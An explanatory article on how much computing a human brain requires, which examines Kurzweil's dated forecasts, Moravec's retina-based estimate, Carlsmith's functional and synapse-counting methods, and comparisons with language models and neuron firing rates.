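# How much computing the human brain requires, and whether it can be simulated on the predicted dates

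## What was predicted, and the terms it depends on

Neuroscientists, roboticists and forecasters have published estimates of how fast a computer would have to run to do what a human brain does. Most are in elementary arithmetic steps per second, and they differ by many powers of ten. Much of the spread comes from different meanings of "what a human brain does". A working model of every nerve cell would need much more computing than a machine that recognises faces and holds a conversation as well as a person. A copy of a particular person, including their memories, would also need data about that person.

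The estimates reached a wide public because forecasters used them to predict when human-level machines would arrive. A forecaster chooses a figure for the computing speed the brain requires, then extends the historical trend in computer speed until it reaches that figure. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for early text-scanning and speech-recognition systems, applied this method at length in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and critics have argued over his dates ever since.

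### The dates in the 2005 book

Kurzweil estimated that a computer would need to perform 10^16 (10 quadrillion) calculations per second, or cps, to re-create human pattern recognition, intellect and emotional intelligence. He based this figure mostly on scaling up from software that already imitated small parts of the brain. "Uploading", his word for transferring one person's knowledge, skills and personality to a computer, might require modeling individual neurons and their parts. He estimated that this would take about 10^19 cps, a thousand times more.

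| Milestone | Dates Kurzweil gave in the book |
|---|---|
| 10^16 cps in a supercomputer | End of the 2000s; "early in the next decade"; 2013 on his supercomputer chart |
| 10^19 cps in a supercomputer, for uploading | 2025 on the same chart |
| 10^16 cps for $1,000 | About 2020; 2023; 2025 |
| Software that reproduces human intelligence | Mid-2020s; about a decade after the $1,000 hardware |
| A computer that judges cannot tell from a person in conversation (the Turing test) | End of the 2020s |

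The supercomputer dates agree fairly well. IBM was planning a 10^15 cps machine for 2007, and Kurzweil extrapolated from there to 10^16 cps early in the 2010s. In an interview with Computerworld, he gave a slightly earlier date, saying that two Japanese supercomputers would reach 10^16 cps by 2010.

The $1,000 dates differ because they rest on different assumptions. Kurzweil's projection for ordinary personal computers reached 10^16 cps in 2025. He then brought the date forward to about 2020, on the grounds that special-purpose chips could do repetitive calculations far more cheaply and that networks could borrow the idle time of other people's computers. The 2023 date comes from a formula in the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, which Kurzweil matched to data on twentieth-century machines. With S standing for the cps that $1,000 buys, the formula is

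S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

The year appears in an exponent within another exponent, so the growth rate of S also increases. S passes 10^16 in about 2023 and 10^19 less than nine years later.

Because the growth is so steep, Kurzweil thought errors in the brain estimate hardly mattered. He wrote that an estimate a thousand times too low would delay the predicted dates by only about eight years, and one a billion times too low by about twenty-one. His supercomputer chart implies a longer delay, with twelve years for the thousandfold step from 10^16 to 10^19. In either case, the argument applies only to the hardware dates, and only while the growth continues.

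Kurzweil called hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, that is, from working out how its regions process information. He again based his optimism on growth rates, writing that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of databases of brain scans and models were doubling every year. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the research group AI Impacts objects that he describes understanding as growing fast but never measures that growth in years or compares it with the growth of hardware. His argument therefore does not show that the software would arrive in time. This objection seems right. Kurzweil could date the hardware by projecting when its growth would reach a threshold, but software has no such threshold because nobody can state how much scanning data adds up to understanding.

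### One decade or two

In August 2010 Kurzweil spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of artificial intelligence. Priya Ganapati reported in *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020* that reverse-engineering the brain well enough to simulate it might be "only a decade away". The biologist PZ Myers attacked the forecast on his blog. Kurzweil replied that he had said two decades and had been talking about understanding the brain's basic principles of operation.

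The evidence on the date favours Kurzweil. The single decade appears only in Ganapati's headline and paraphrase, and none of the remarks she quotes from him contains a date. Three months earlier, in *Kurzweil to discuss the brain at H+ Summit* (2010), a Kurzweil Library notice for a different talk, he had said the world was "only two decades from fully modeling and simulating the human brain". The neurologist Steven Novella, commenting on the quarrel in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), also gave 2030 as the date Kurzweil had used before.

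The other half of the reply is harder to accept as it stands. "Fully modeling and simulating" a brain is a much larger achievement than grasping its basic principles. Ganapati does quote Kurzweil as wanting to understand "the principle of operation of the brain" more than to build a grand simulation, but Kurzweil had told Computerworld to expect a "very accurate detailed simulation" of all the brain's regions by the late 2020s. He made both modest and ambitious versions of the prediction, sometimes within months of each other.

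The two decades can also be counted from either the 2005 book or the 2010 talk. In the book, Kurzweil promised "a detailed understanding of how all the regions of the human brain work" within two decades, which points to about 2025. Counting from the talk gives 2030. When O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, asked him how long a functioning artificial brain would take, he answered that he had "consistently said 2029". As of December 2026, only the 2005 version's deadline has passed, so anyone judging "the twenty-year prediction" has to specify which wording they mean.

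Myers wrote on Freethought Blogs that he saw no problem in principle with replicating the brain artificially, but he called Kurzweil's timeline "absurd" and thought Kurzweil hugely underestimated the complexities. They also disagreed about whether the small size of the human genome shows that the brain's design is simple, but their disagreement about dates was about how fast neuroscience would progress.

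### Enough hardware, a known design, a copied brain

Forecasts of this kind run three claims together, and each could be true without the others.

One claim is that computers have enough raw capacity, which could be true even if nobody knows what program to run on them. Kurzweil himself made this point in *Kurzweil, Ray*, an interview for the management writer Tom Peters's website, saying that without the software "we'll just have very fast calculators".

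Neuroscientists might work out how the brain's regions operate before any computer can simulate them in real time, with one second of brain activity taking one second of computing. Meteorologists had usable equations for the weather decades before any machine could solve them in time for a forecast. Knowing the brain's general design also would not provide any individual's memories, which depend on the detail each brain acquires over a lifetime.

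Copying a particular brain might require little understanding of how it works as a whole. Kurzweil (2000) described a scenario in which engineers scan a brain into a database and re-create its processes in a sufficiently large computer. They would need to understand the local processes, but "not necessarily the full global process". He imagined a copy of himself, made in 2035, that would act as if it were Ray Kurzweil. Such a copy could run on a computer too slow to match a living brain's speed, if the computer had enough memory to hold it.

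Three easily confused terms describe how closely a machine must resemble a brain. The loosest, functional equivalence, requires only that the machine perform the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, by any internal method. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) takes its definitions of the two stricter terms, simulation and emulation, from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008). A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but need not reproduce their internal causes. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causes, at a chosen level of biological detail.

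Their example is a large language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from text, trained on one person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent a plausible answer. A true emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. The two differ because many different brains could have written the same diary, so it contains too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. More text would narrow the possibilities, but the model would still be learning from the writer's output rather than from the brain that produced it.

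Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish between whether a model is an emulation and how faithful it is, which can be measured by how well its predictions match the living brain. They reserve "whole brain" for models that include at least 90 percent of the animal's neurons, because other researchers use the phrase inconsistently.

Kurzweil uses these terms differently. His "functional simulation", which he put at 10^16 cps, is closest to functional equivalence, but he also spoke of "emulating" the brain's regions at that speed. Only his 10^19 cps figure, for modelling neurons and their parts, is for emulation in the stricter sense. Neuroscientists also call a large run of generic model neurons a brain simulation, even when the network matches no particular brain and performs no task. A headline announcing a "human-scale brain simulation" can therefore describe a network that meets none of these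 definitions.

### The brain in numbers

A human brain contains about 86 billion neurons. Older estimates, including Kurzweil's, use the round figure of 100 billion (10^11), which is about a sixth too high. The error hardly matters, because estimates based on that figure differ by factors of a thousand.

A typical neuron has a cell body, branching input fibres called dendrites, and a single output fibre, the axon, which may also branch many times. Neurons communicate mainly by spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel along the axon. At its far end, the axon meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. When a spike arrives at a typical synapse, the synapse releases a chemical that pushes the receiving neuron's voltage slightly up or down. The dendrites combine thousands of these effects, and if the total drives the voltage past a threshold, the receiving neuron fires a spike. Synapses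 also change in strength with experience, and most neuroscientists think that much of what a person has learned is stored in those strengths and in the pattern of connections.

Synapses far outnumber neurons, so they dominate most estimates of computing and memory. Their number is less certain, with estimates usually ranging from 10^14 to 10^15. Kurzweil assumed a thousand connections per neuron, which gives 10^14 for the whole brain. Ganapati's article gives 22 billion neurons and 220 trillion synapses for the cortex alone, or ten thousand synapses per neuron.

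The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, handles much of perception, planning and language. The cerebellum, a smaller structure at the back of the head, helps coordinate movement. It holds well over half of the brain's neurons, wired in a repeating pattern. This uneven distribution affects estimates that scale up from one region to the whole brain, because a region's share of the brain's weight is not the same as its share of the neurons, and neither may match its share of the computing.

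All of this runs on about 20 watts, a third of what an old 60-watt light bulb used.

### Speed, memory and bandwidth

The usual measure of computing speed is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers that the computer stores in a form like scientific notation. Kurzweil's "calculations per second" (cps) is a looser term, but he equated a million gigaflops, or 10^15 FLOP/s, with 10^15 cps, so one cps can stand for roughly one FLOP/s. A petaFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s and an exaFLOP/s is 10^18. His two thresholds are thus 10 petaFLOP/s for functional simulation and 10 exaFLOP/s for neuron-level simulation.

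Estimates of the brain's computing power are usually accurate only to within an order of magnitude (a factor of ten), and often not even that. In this field, 2 × 10^15 and 6 × 10^15 count as agreement. A disagreement as large as 10^15 versus 10^18 usually means that researchers are counting different things.

A computer simulating the brain needs enough memory to store the state of the model, as well as enough speed to run it. If the model represents each synapse separately, the storage grows with the number of synapses. Kurzweil estimated that his functional approach would need about 10^13 bits, a little over a terabyte, which he expected $1,000 to buy by around 2018. According to Ganapati's article, Dharmendra Modha, who led brain-inspired computing at IBM, thought a simulation of the human brain would take at least 36.8 petaFLOP/s and 3.2 petabytes of memory. That much memory would provide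 about 15 bytes for each of 220 trillion synapses. Modha's speed requirement is less than four times Kurzweil's, but his memory requirement is more than two thousand times as large.

Bandwidth is the rate at which data can move between memory and processor, or between processors. A brain's synapses both store information and help process it, whereas a conventional computer has to fetch each synaptic strength from memory before using it. If a model is spread across many chips, they also have to send spikes to each other as messages. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and the links between processors, ahead of processing power, as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulations on the scale of a mammal's brain. They estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes only about 0.1 petaFLOP/s, which a single high-end graphics chip of 2025 can deliver, but also one to two terabytes of memory.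 The chip they cite holds 288 gigabytes, so the model would need between four and seven of them, and they would have to exchange spikes quickly enough to keep the model synchronized.

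## Scaling up from functions that software already performs

Kurzweil derived his figure of 10^16 cps without modelling neurons. He started from jobs that a known part of the brain does and that software could already do about as well. He then multiplied the software's running cost by the ratio of the whole brain to that part:

brain's operations per second ≈ software's operations per second × (whole brain ÷ part)

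Joseph Carlsmith calls this the functional method in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report he wrote for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the report.

The case for the method is that engineers can often do an organ's job without copying its tissue. Kurzweil pointed to implants, then in trials, that did one of the pancreas's jobs by measuring blood glucose and releasing insulin to match, without simulating the pancreas cell by cell. If the brain is similar, an estimate based on simulating every synapse will be too high. But the software may do only some of the work of the brain part it is compared with, and that part may be unlike the rest of the brain. It is also unclear whether to scale up by weight, number of neurons, number of synapses or energy use,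 and these give very different estimates.

### Moravec's retina estimate

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known estimate of this kind. He based it on the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because physiologists understood it unusually well and robot-vision programmers had already written software for similar operations.

The retina sends its output to the brain through the optic nerve, a cable of about a million fibres. Each fibre is the axon of one ganglion cell, and it carries signals about one small patch of the image. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, treated each signal as the detection of either an edge (a difference in brightness across the patch) or motion (a difference over time). In his experience a robot-vision program needed about 100 computer instructions for one such detection, and the retina seemed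 to process about ten images a second. So the retina's work costs

10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second.

Moravec estimated that the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying his figure for the retina by 10^5 gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain, or 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). At this level of precision, instructions and floating-point operations are interchangeable, though they are not quite the same.

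Dividing 10^14 instructions per second among 100 billion neurons gives each neuron only 1,000. Moravec acknowledged that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 finely timed spikes per second. He had in mind very efficient programs that reproduce the combined work of groups of about a thousand neurons, so his estimate applies only to functional equivalence.

Moravec checked his retina-based estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special-purpose chips that did the work of a 3-million-MIPS machine. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) put this at about one-thirtieth of his figure for a human brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, and he took this as support for the retina estimate.

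The support is weak, because nobody had measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain played chess. If Moravec had put the brain at 10^16, Deep Blue would have had about one three-thousandth of the brain's power, and an efficiency of one three-thousandth would have sounded just as plausible. People can be much less efficient than that at tasks the brain did not evolve for. Moravec himself rated human general-purpose calculation at below a millionth of a MIPS, which is less than one instruction per second.

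Moravec made two lower estimates before reaching 10^14. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that in the early 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain and in computer circuits, and estimated about 10^12 operations per second. Colleagues thought this horribly pessimistic, since the computers available to them ran at about 10^6. In the 1980s he estimated 10^9 for the retina and scaled it up by neuron count to get 10^13. For the 1998 book he scaled by volume instead, reasoning that neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14. The tenfold increase came from the change of ratio, not from any new finding about the retina.

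Even the 10^13 estimate depends on which retinal cells are counted. Moravec's 1998 chapter uses round numbers of 10^8 neurons in the retina and 10^11 in the brain, a ratio of 1,000, which gives an estimate of only 10^12. A ratio nearer 10,000 requires leaving out the light-sensitive cells, which make up most of the retina's neurons.

### How Kurzweil arrived at 10^16

In the 2005 book Kurzweil combined Moravec's estimate with two others.

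| Function and part of the brain | Cost of the software | Basis for scaling | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge and motion detection in the retina | 10^9 instructions per second | Brain 75,000 times heavier than the relevant layer | About 10^14 |
| Locating sounds, in the auditory regions | 10^11 cps | At least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons | About 10^14 |
| A patch of cerebellum with 10^4 neurons | 10^8 cps | 10^11 neurons in the brain | About 10^15 |

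The sound estimate came from Lloyd Watts, whose group wrote software that separates the voices in a conference call by working out where each speaker is. One of the main cues is the tiny difference in when a sound reaches each ear. Watts estimated that doing this as well as a person takes 10^11 cps. Kurzweil multiplied this by a thousand to cover the whole brain, because the regions responsible hold at least 0.1 percent of its neurons. If they hold more, the multiplier should be smaller, so the result is better read as an upper bound. The cerebellum estimate came from a simulation at the University of Texas that used about 10^4 cps per neuron.

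None of the three inputs gives 10^16. Kurzweil wrote that they pointed to between 10^14 and 10^15 cps, and that he would use "a more conservative figure of 10^16" because reverse-engineering of the brain was at an early stage. The number that fixed his hardware dates is thus a safety margin, ten times his highest input and a hundred times the other two. (His 10^19 for uploading came from a separate calculation about synapses.)

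Kurzweil argued that the agreement among the three estimates corroborated the method. But he scaled the retina by weight and the other two by neuron count. Had he used neuron counts for all three, the retina would have given 10^12 to 10^13 cps, and the estimates would have differed by a factor of at least a hundred. The cerebellum estimate is just as sensitive to this choice. According to Carlsmith, the cerebellum holds about 69 billion neurons, roughly 80 percent of the brain's total, but only about 10 percent of its mass. At 10^4 cps per neuron, the whole cerebellum would need about 7 × 10^14 cps. Scaling that up by mass gives 7 × 10^15 cps for the brain, seven times what Kurzweil got from the same simulation. The estimates therefore seem to agree only to within two or three orders of magnitude, much less closely than he claimed.

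Kurzweil later dropped the margin. *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a review on a personal blog, reports that his *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) puts the brain at 10^14 calculations per second. According to the review, Kurzweil says more than once that if this figure proves too low, enough computing for a much more detailed simulation will arrive soon afterwards, which is the same growth argument he made in 2005.

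Kurzweil gave a lower number while promoting the book. In the radio interview *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (Science Friday, 2024), he said he had figured on "about a trillion calculations per second", or 10^12. He had just been quoting computer speeds per dollar, so he may have meant a trillion per dollar, which would be 10^15 for $1,000. The reviewer's 10^14 is the better guide to the book, since it is easy to misspeak in an offhand radio remark. Two of Kurzweil's three original inputs also led to 10^14.

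### Testing the method on the retina

Moravec's software detected edges and motion, but the retina also anticipates the path of a moving object, signals when an expected flash fails to arrive, adjusts to changing light levels and suppresses vision during rapid eye movements. An estimate based only on detecting edges and motion therefore leaves out some of the retina's computation, and it is hard to say how much.

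Carlsmith looked for an answer in two artificial neural networks, programs built from layers of simple units whose connection strengths are adjusted during training. Researchers had trained both to predict the spikes of ganglion cells responding to natural scenes. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) used salamander cells, and their network's predictions had a correlation above 0.7 with the recorded responses. The cells' own reliability was about 0.8, which left little room for improvement. Batty and colleagues (2017) used primate cells, and their network captured around 80 percent of the variation that a model could explain.

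The salamander network needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to predict a single cell, but most of that computation happens in its first layer, which many cells can share. The requirement per cell is about 10^7 FLOP/s if 2,500 cells share the layer, and about 2 × 10^9 if only the 5 to 15 cells of a typical experiment do. Carlsmith used the lower figure but was unsure which number of cells was right. For the primate network, he estimated about 10^8 FLOP/s per cell. At 10^7 or 10^8 FLOP/s per cell, a whole retina with a million ganglion cells would need 10^13 or 10^14 FLOP/s, ten thousand to a hundred thousand times Moravec's 10^9.

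The table shows what happens when these figures are scaled up to the brain by each of the available ratios.

| Ratio used | Brain ÷ retina | From Moravec's 10^9 | From the two neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^19 |
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^18 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^20 |
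| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 to 4 × 10^17 |

The choice of ratio changes the answer by a factor of a thousand or more, whether one starts from Moravec's software or from the neural networks. Some of the ratios are also uncertain. Moravec put the retina's weight at 0.02 grams, apparently counting only the fifth of its thickness that processes images, whereas the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar put it at 0.4 grams. Using Sarpeshkar's weight lowers Moravec's estimate from 10^14 to about 4 × 10^12.

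When Moravec (1998) set out his case in the journal article *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Anders Sandberg objected to the ratio. He argued that tissue in the retina and tissue in the brain have different structures and face different constraints, so their volumes are not comparable. He preferred to count neurons. Moravec replied that evolution can replace one large neuron with two small ones that together use the same energy and materials, so a count of neurons means little when the retina's are unusually small and tightly packed. I think each man gave a good reason to distrust the other's ratio, but neither showed that his own tracks computation.

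The retina may also be a poor sample of the brain. It probably changes less with experience than the cortex does, its neurons have fewer connections, and signals run mostly one way through it, with little of the feedback common elsewhere. These differences suggest that the rest of the brain does more computing per neuron. Moravec suggested instead that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into average neural tissue, because vision matters so much to survival. Markus Meister, a neuroscientist who studies the retina, told Carlsmith that it was not particularly simple compared with other circuits.

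Carlsmith treated the high figures from the neural networks as only weak evidence. The researchers had set out to predict spikes accurately, not to do the retina's job with little computing, and nobody had established how small a network would suffice. He also found it surprising that the functions Moravec left out would multiply the computing required by ten thousand or more. Barak Pearlmutter, another of the experts he consulted, expected Moravec's robot-vision figures to be accurate. Some programs that recognise whole objects, presumably detecting edges along the way, run on about 10^10 FLOP/s, half of what the salamander network needs for 2,500 cells.

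### Image recognition and the visual cortex

Another estimate starts from object-recognition programs. EfficientNet-B2 sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, and the correct label is among its top five guesses about 95 percent of the time, which is roughly human accuracy on the same test. It uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten images a second, so the program would need about 10^10 FLOP/s to match that pace.

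The corresponding part of the brain is the visual cortex, which Carlsmith estimated contains 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons. The comparison has some biological support. Units in the early layers of such classifiers respond to lines and edges, as neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) do. Networks trained only to label pictures are also among the best predictors of how neurons in the visual cortex fire.

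To scale up from the classifier to the brain, Carlsmith also needed to know what share of the visual cortex's capacity goes into this kind of classification, and how much more computing a program would need to do it as well as people. He had no measurement of either, so he tried a range of values.

| Case | Share of visual cortex used | Extra computing for human level | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
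| Low | 10 percent | 10 times | 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s |
| Middle | 1 percent | 100 times | 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s |
| High | 0.3 percent (1 percent of V1) | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s |

In the middle case, for example, 1 percent of the visual cortex is 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the whole brain. Multiplying 10^10 FLOP/s by 100 gives 10^12, and dividing that by the share gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

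Carlsmith called the two inputs "very made-up", and the evidence he collected supports that judgment, because the visual cortex does much more than label pictures. In mice, neurons in V1 also respond to the animal's own movements and to where it believes it is in a maze. When Cadena and colleagues (2019) recorded from 307 neurons in monkeys' V1, the image explained more than 15 percent of the variation in firing for only about half of them.

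Human-level performance is also hard to define. Classifiers of that period lost about 40 to 45 percentage points of accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of everyday photographs chosen to differ from the usual training pictures, although a much larger model had recovered some of the loss by 2020. People also recognise far more than 1,000 kinds of thing, and can even recognise a particular mug. The computing required also depends on the task. A program that locates every object in a picture used about 300 times as much computing as one that gives the picture a single label.

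His deepest doubt was whether the share of the cortex has a true value at all. He compared it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. A wheelbarrow does some of a horse's work, but no fraction is the right answer, and a cautious-sounding one such as a millionth is no better founded than any other. This seems more serious than the missing measurements, because better data would not fix it.

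For these reasons Carlsmith gave the functional method less weight than his estimates from synapses and spikes, which ran from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He still took it as a weak sign that this range was not far too low, because pushing the visual-cortex estimate well above 10^17 requires assuming that the classifier does only about a thousandth of the computing needed to match 1 percent of V1.

### Language models as a newer case

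Estimates based on language software are lower. Carlsmith reports two that the engineer Eric Drexler made in 2019. The first uses a speech-recognition system that rivalled human transcribers and ran on about 10^9 FLOP/s. Drexler assumed that the task occupies at least 0.1 percent of the brain, which gives at most 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. For machine translation, he assumed 10^11 FLOP/s and 1 percent of the brain, which gives 10^13 FLOP/s.

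Large language models now do much more than either system. Such a model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each token the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition for every parameter (adjustable number) it uses, so

FLOP/s ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens per second.

The word "active" matters because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released for anyone to download in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion of them per token. At 50 tokens per second, more than ten times as fast as people talk, it needs about 3.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s. That is about 1/27 of 10^14 and less than 1/2,000 of 10^16. The formula leaves out the computation needed to relate each token to earlier text, which grows with the length of the document.

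DeepSeek-V3 is two years old, and the companies with the strongest models generally do not publish parameter counts. But by the formula, a model running at 50 tokens per second would need at least a trillion active parameters to reach 10^14 FLOP/s, and a hundred trillion to reach 10^16.

An estimate for the whole brain depends on what percentage of it the model replaces. The total is about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s if the model replaces 1 percent of the brain, and about 4 × 10^13 if it replaces 10 percent. Both totals are close to Moravec's figure, but nobody has a principled way to choose the percentage.

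A narrower and safer inference is that when a program does a task as well as a person, the computing it uses is enough for that task, however much the brain uses. By 2026 language models match skilled people at much of programming, mathematics and translation, but this doesn't establish how much computing is enough for tasks the models don't do. A model that handles only text does not see, keep a body upright or guide a hand, so the comparison covers little of what the cerebellum does, and the cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons. The model's parameters also normally stay fixed while it runs, whereas a person keeps learning during the task.

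### Running a model and training it

All the figures so far are for running a finished program. Training one takes far more computing, because it involves running the program an enormous number of times and adjusting it after each batch of examples. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image classifier that used about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture and about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

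The gap is wider for language models. DeepSeek trained its model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Under a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, three times as many as running the model, because the computer also has to work backwards through the network to find each adjustment. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s, in the middle of the range from 10^14 to 10^16, would need about a century to finish. A person who heard 30,000 words a day would need about a million years to hear that much text, so the brain learns language from far less data.

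Moravec anticipated this division of labour in 1998. He expected manufacturers to train robots' programs on supercomputers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as any computer a robot could carry, then copy the results into each robot. In this scheme, Kurzweil's dates for brain-scale computing at $1,000 apply to the robot's computer. If the software has to come from training, somebody must first produce it on a much larger machine.

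## Counting synapses, spikes and operations

Most estimates of the brain's computing start from its signals, not from software that does similar work. Whenever a spike reaches a synapse, a program imitating the brain has to work out what happens to the receiving neuron. The total cost is a product of four numbers:

FLOP/s = neurons × synapses per neuron × signals per synapse per second × operations per signal

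Azevedo and colleagues (2009) measured the number of neurons, 86 billion, to within about ten percent. Synapses are harder to count because they are 200 to 500 nanometres across, visible only with an electron microscope, and start to decay soon after death. Most estimates fall between 1,000 and 10,000 per neuron. The number of spikes depends on how often neurons fire, which varies enormously from cell to cell. The number of operations rests on a judgement, rather than a measurement, of how much of what happens at a synapse the program has to reproduce.

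### Where the well-known totals come from

Kurzweil used the formula in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He gave each of 10^11 neurons 1,000 connections and assumed that every connection performed 200 calculations per second:

10^11 × 10^3 × 200 × 1 = 2 × 10^16

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, assumed 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second at each synapse and 5 bits per signal, and counted each bit as an operation. For 10^11 neurons, this comes to 2.5 × 10^17 operations per second, which he gave as 10^17. He thought the true value could not be much higher and might be much lower, because large pools of neurons often have to fire together to stand out from the brain's background noise.

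Kurzweil's 2005 figure for uploading a person, 10^19, comes from the same multiplication with one input changed. He reasoned that a connection needs about five milliseconds to reset, so it can carry 200 signals per second. That gives 2 × 10^16 signals per second for the whole brain, which he rounded down to 10^16, as if the rate were 100. He then allowed 1,000 calculations for each signal, to cover the complicated ways in which inputs interact in the dendrites:

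10^11 × 10^3 × 10^2 × 10^3 = 10^19

A reset time sets the fastest rate a connection could sustain. It does not indicate how often the connection is in use.

Carlsmith quotes two less familiar estimates that are lower. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, assumed in 1996 that each signal carries one bit and that a computer operation handles 64 bits at once. The physicist Max Tegmark assumed in 2017 that neurons fire about once a second.

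| Estimate | Neurons | Synapses per neuron | Signals per second | Operations per signal | Total | Total at 1 signal per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas, 1996 | 10^10 | 10^3 | 10 | 1/64 | About 10^12 | About 10^11 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^11 | 5 × 10^3 | 100 | 5 | 2.5 × 10^17 | 2.5 × 10^15 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^11 | 10^3 | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10^16 | 10^14 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^11 | 10^3 | 100 | 10^3 | 10^19 | 10^17 |
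| Tegmark, 2017 | 10^11 | 10^4 | 1 | 1 | 10^15 | 10^15 |

Tegmark assumed ten times as many synapses per neuron as Kurzweil did in 1999 but a firing rate 200 times lower, so his total is 20 times lower. Bostrom's total is higher than Kurzweil's from 1999 because he assumed five times as many synapses and five times as many operations per signal, which outweigh his lower firing rate. Freitas and Bostrom converted bits to operations in opposite ways, which alone separates their results by a factor of 320. The five totals span seven powers of ten, but all of them come from counting signals, so they are all wrong if that approach is wrong.

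### How often neurons fire

Evidence can correct the firing rate better than any other input. Wang and colleagues (2016) recorded one type of human cortical neuron, in slices of living tissue, firing at an average of up to 338 spikes per second. Most neurons in working brains fire far more slowly, with recorded rates usually between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second. Nearly all the rat neurons in a survey by Barth and Poulet (2012) fired fewer than 10 times per second.

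Even these recordings may overstate the average firing rate. Experimenters usually find neurons by their spikes, so they tend to miss silent ones. Shoham and colleagues (2005) reviewed evidence for large silent populations, including an estimate that more than 90 percent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly fire. Some cell types, however, are active, such as the large Purkinje cells of the cerebellum.

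Every spike uses energy, and the brain's supply is limited, so Peter Lennie (2003) estimated how often cortical neurons can fire on that supply. He calculated that the human cortex has enough energy for an average of only 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. When he chose every assumption to understate the energy a spike uses, the average rose to 0.94. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and an average of 13 would use more than the whole body does.

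Carlsmith gave most weight to this calculation and adopted a range of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. The experts he consulted tended to use 1 to 10. He accepted that 10 was possible, although Lennie's estimate would then be too low by a factor of 10 to 100. He strongly doubted a rate of 100 spikes per second.

The rates of 100 to 200 signals per second in the older estimates therefore look at least ten times too high, and probably more than a hundred times. At one signal per second, Kurzweil's 1999 method gives 10^14, the same as Moravec's retina estimate, and his uploading figure drops from 10^19 to 10^17. These errors overstated the hardware requirement.

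### Carlsmith's estimate, step by step

Carlsmith made the most thorough estimate of this kind, using what he called the mechanistic method. He reasoned that a process inside a brain cell affects what the brain does only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a program that reproduces those signals can leave out or summarise everything else. He then added up the computation needed to model the signals arriving at synapses, when neurons fire, learning, and any other signalling.

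He began by counting the spikes that arrive at synapses. If the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, then 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive every second.

At the low end, each spike arriving at a synapse takes one operation to simulate. Because a spike either arrives or does not, the program only has to add the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. This addition can be done at low precision. Bartol and colleagues (2015) estimated that a synapse's strength holds at least 4.7 bits of information, and Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough, compared with the 32-bit numbers in a standard floating-point operation.

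Real synapses are more complicated. Many are unreliable, and at some of them a spike triggers the release of neurotransmitter less than one time in ten. A program can imitate this with a random number, which takes little computation. The effect of a spike also rises and fades over some milliseconds, and its timing relative to other spikes can decide whether the neuron fires. Sarpeshkar allowed 40 operations per spike for this. Carlsmith set his upper figure at 100 to leave room for anything else he might have missed, which gave a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for synapses.

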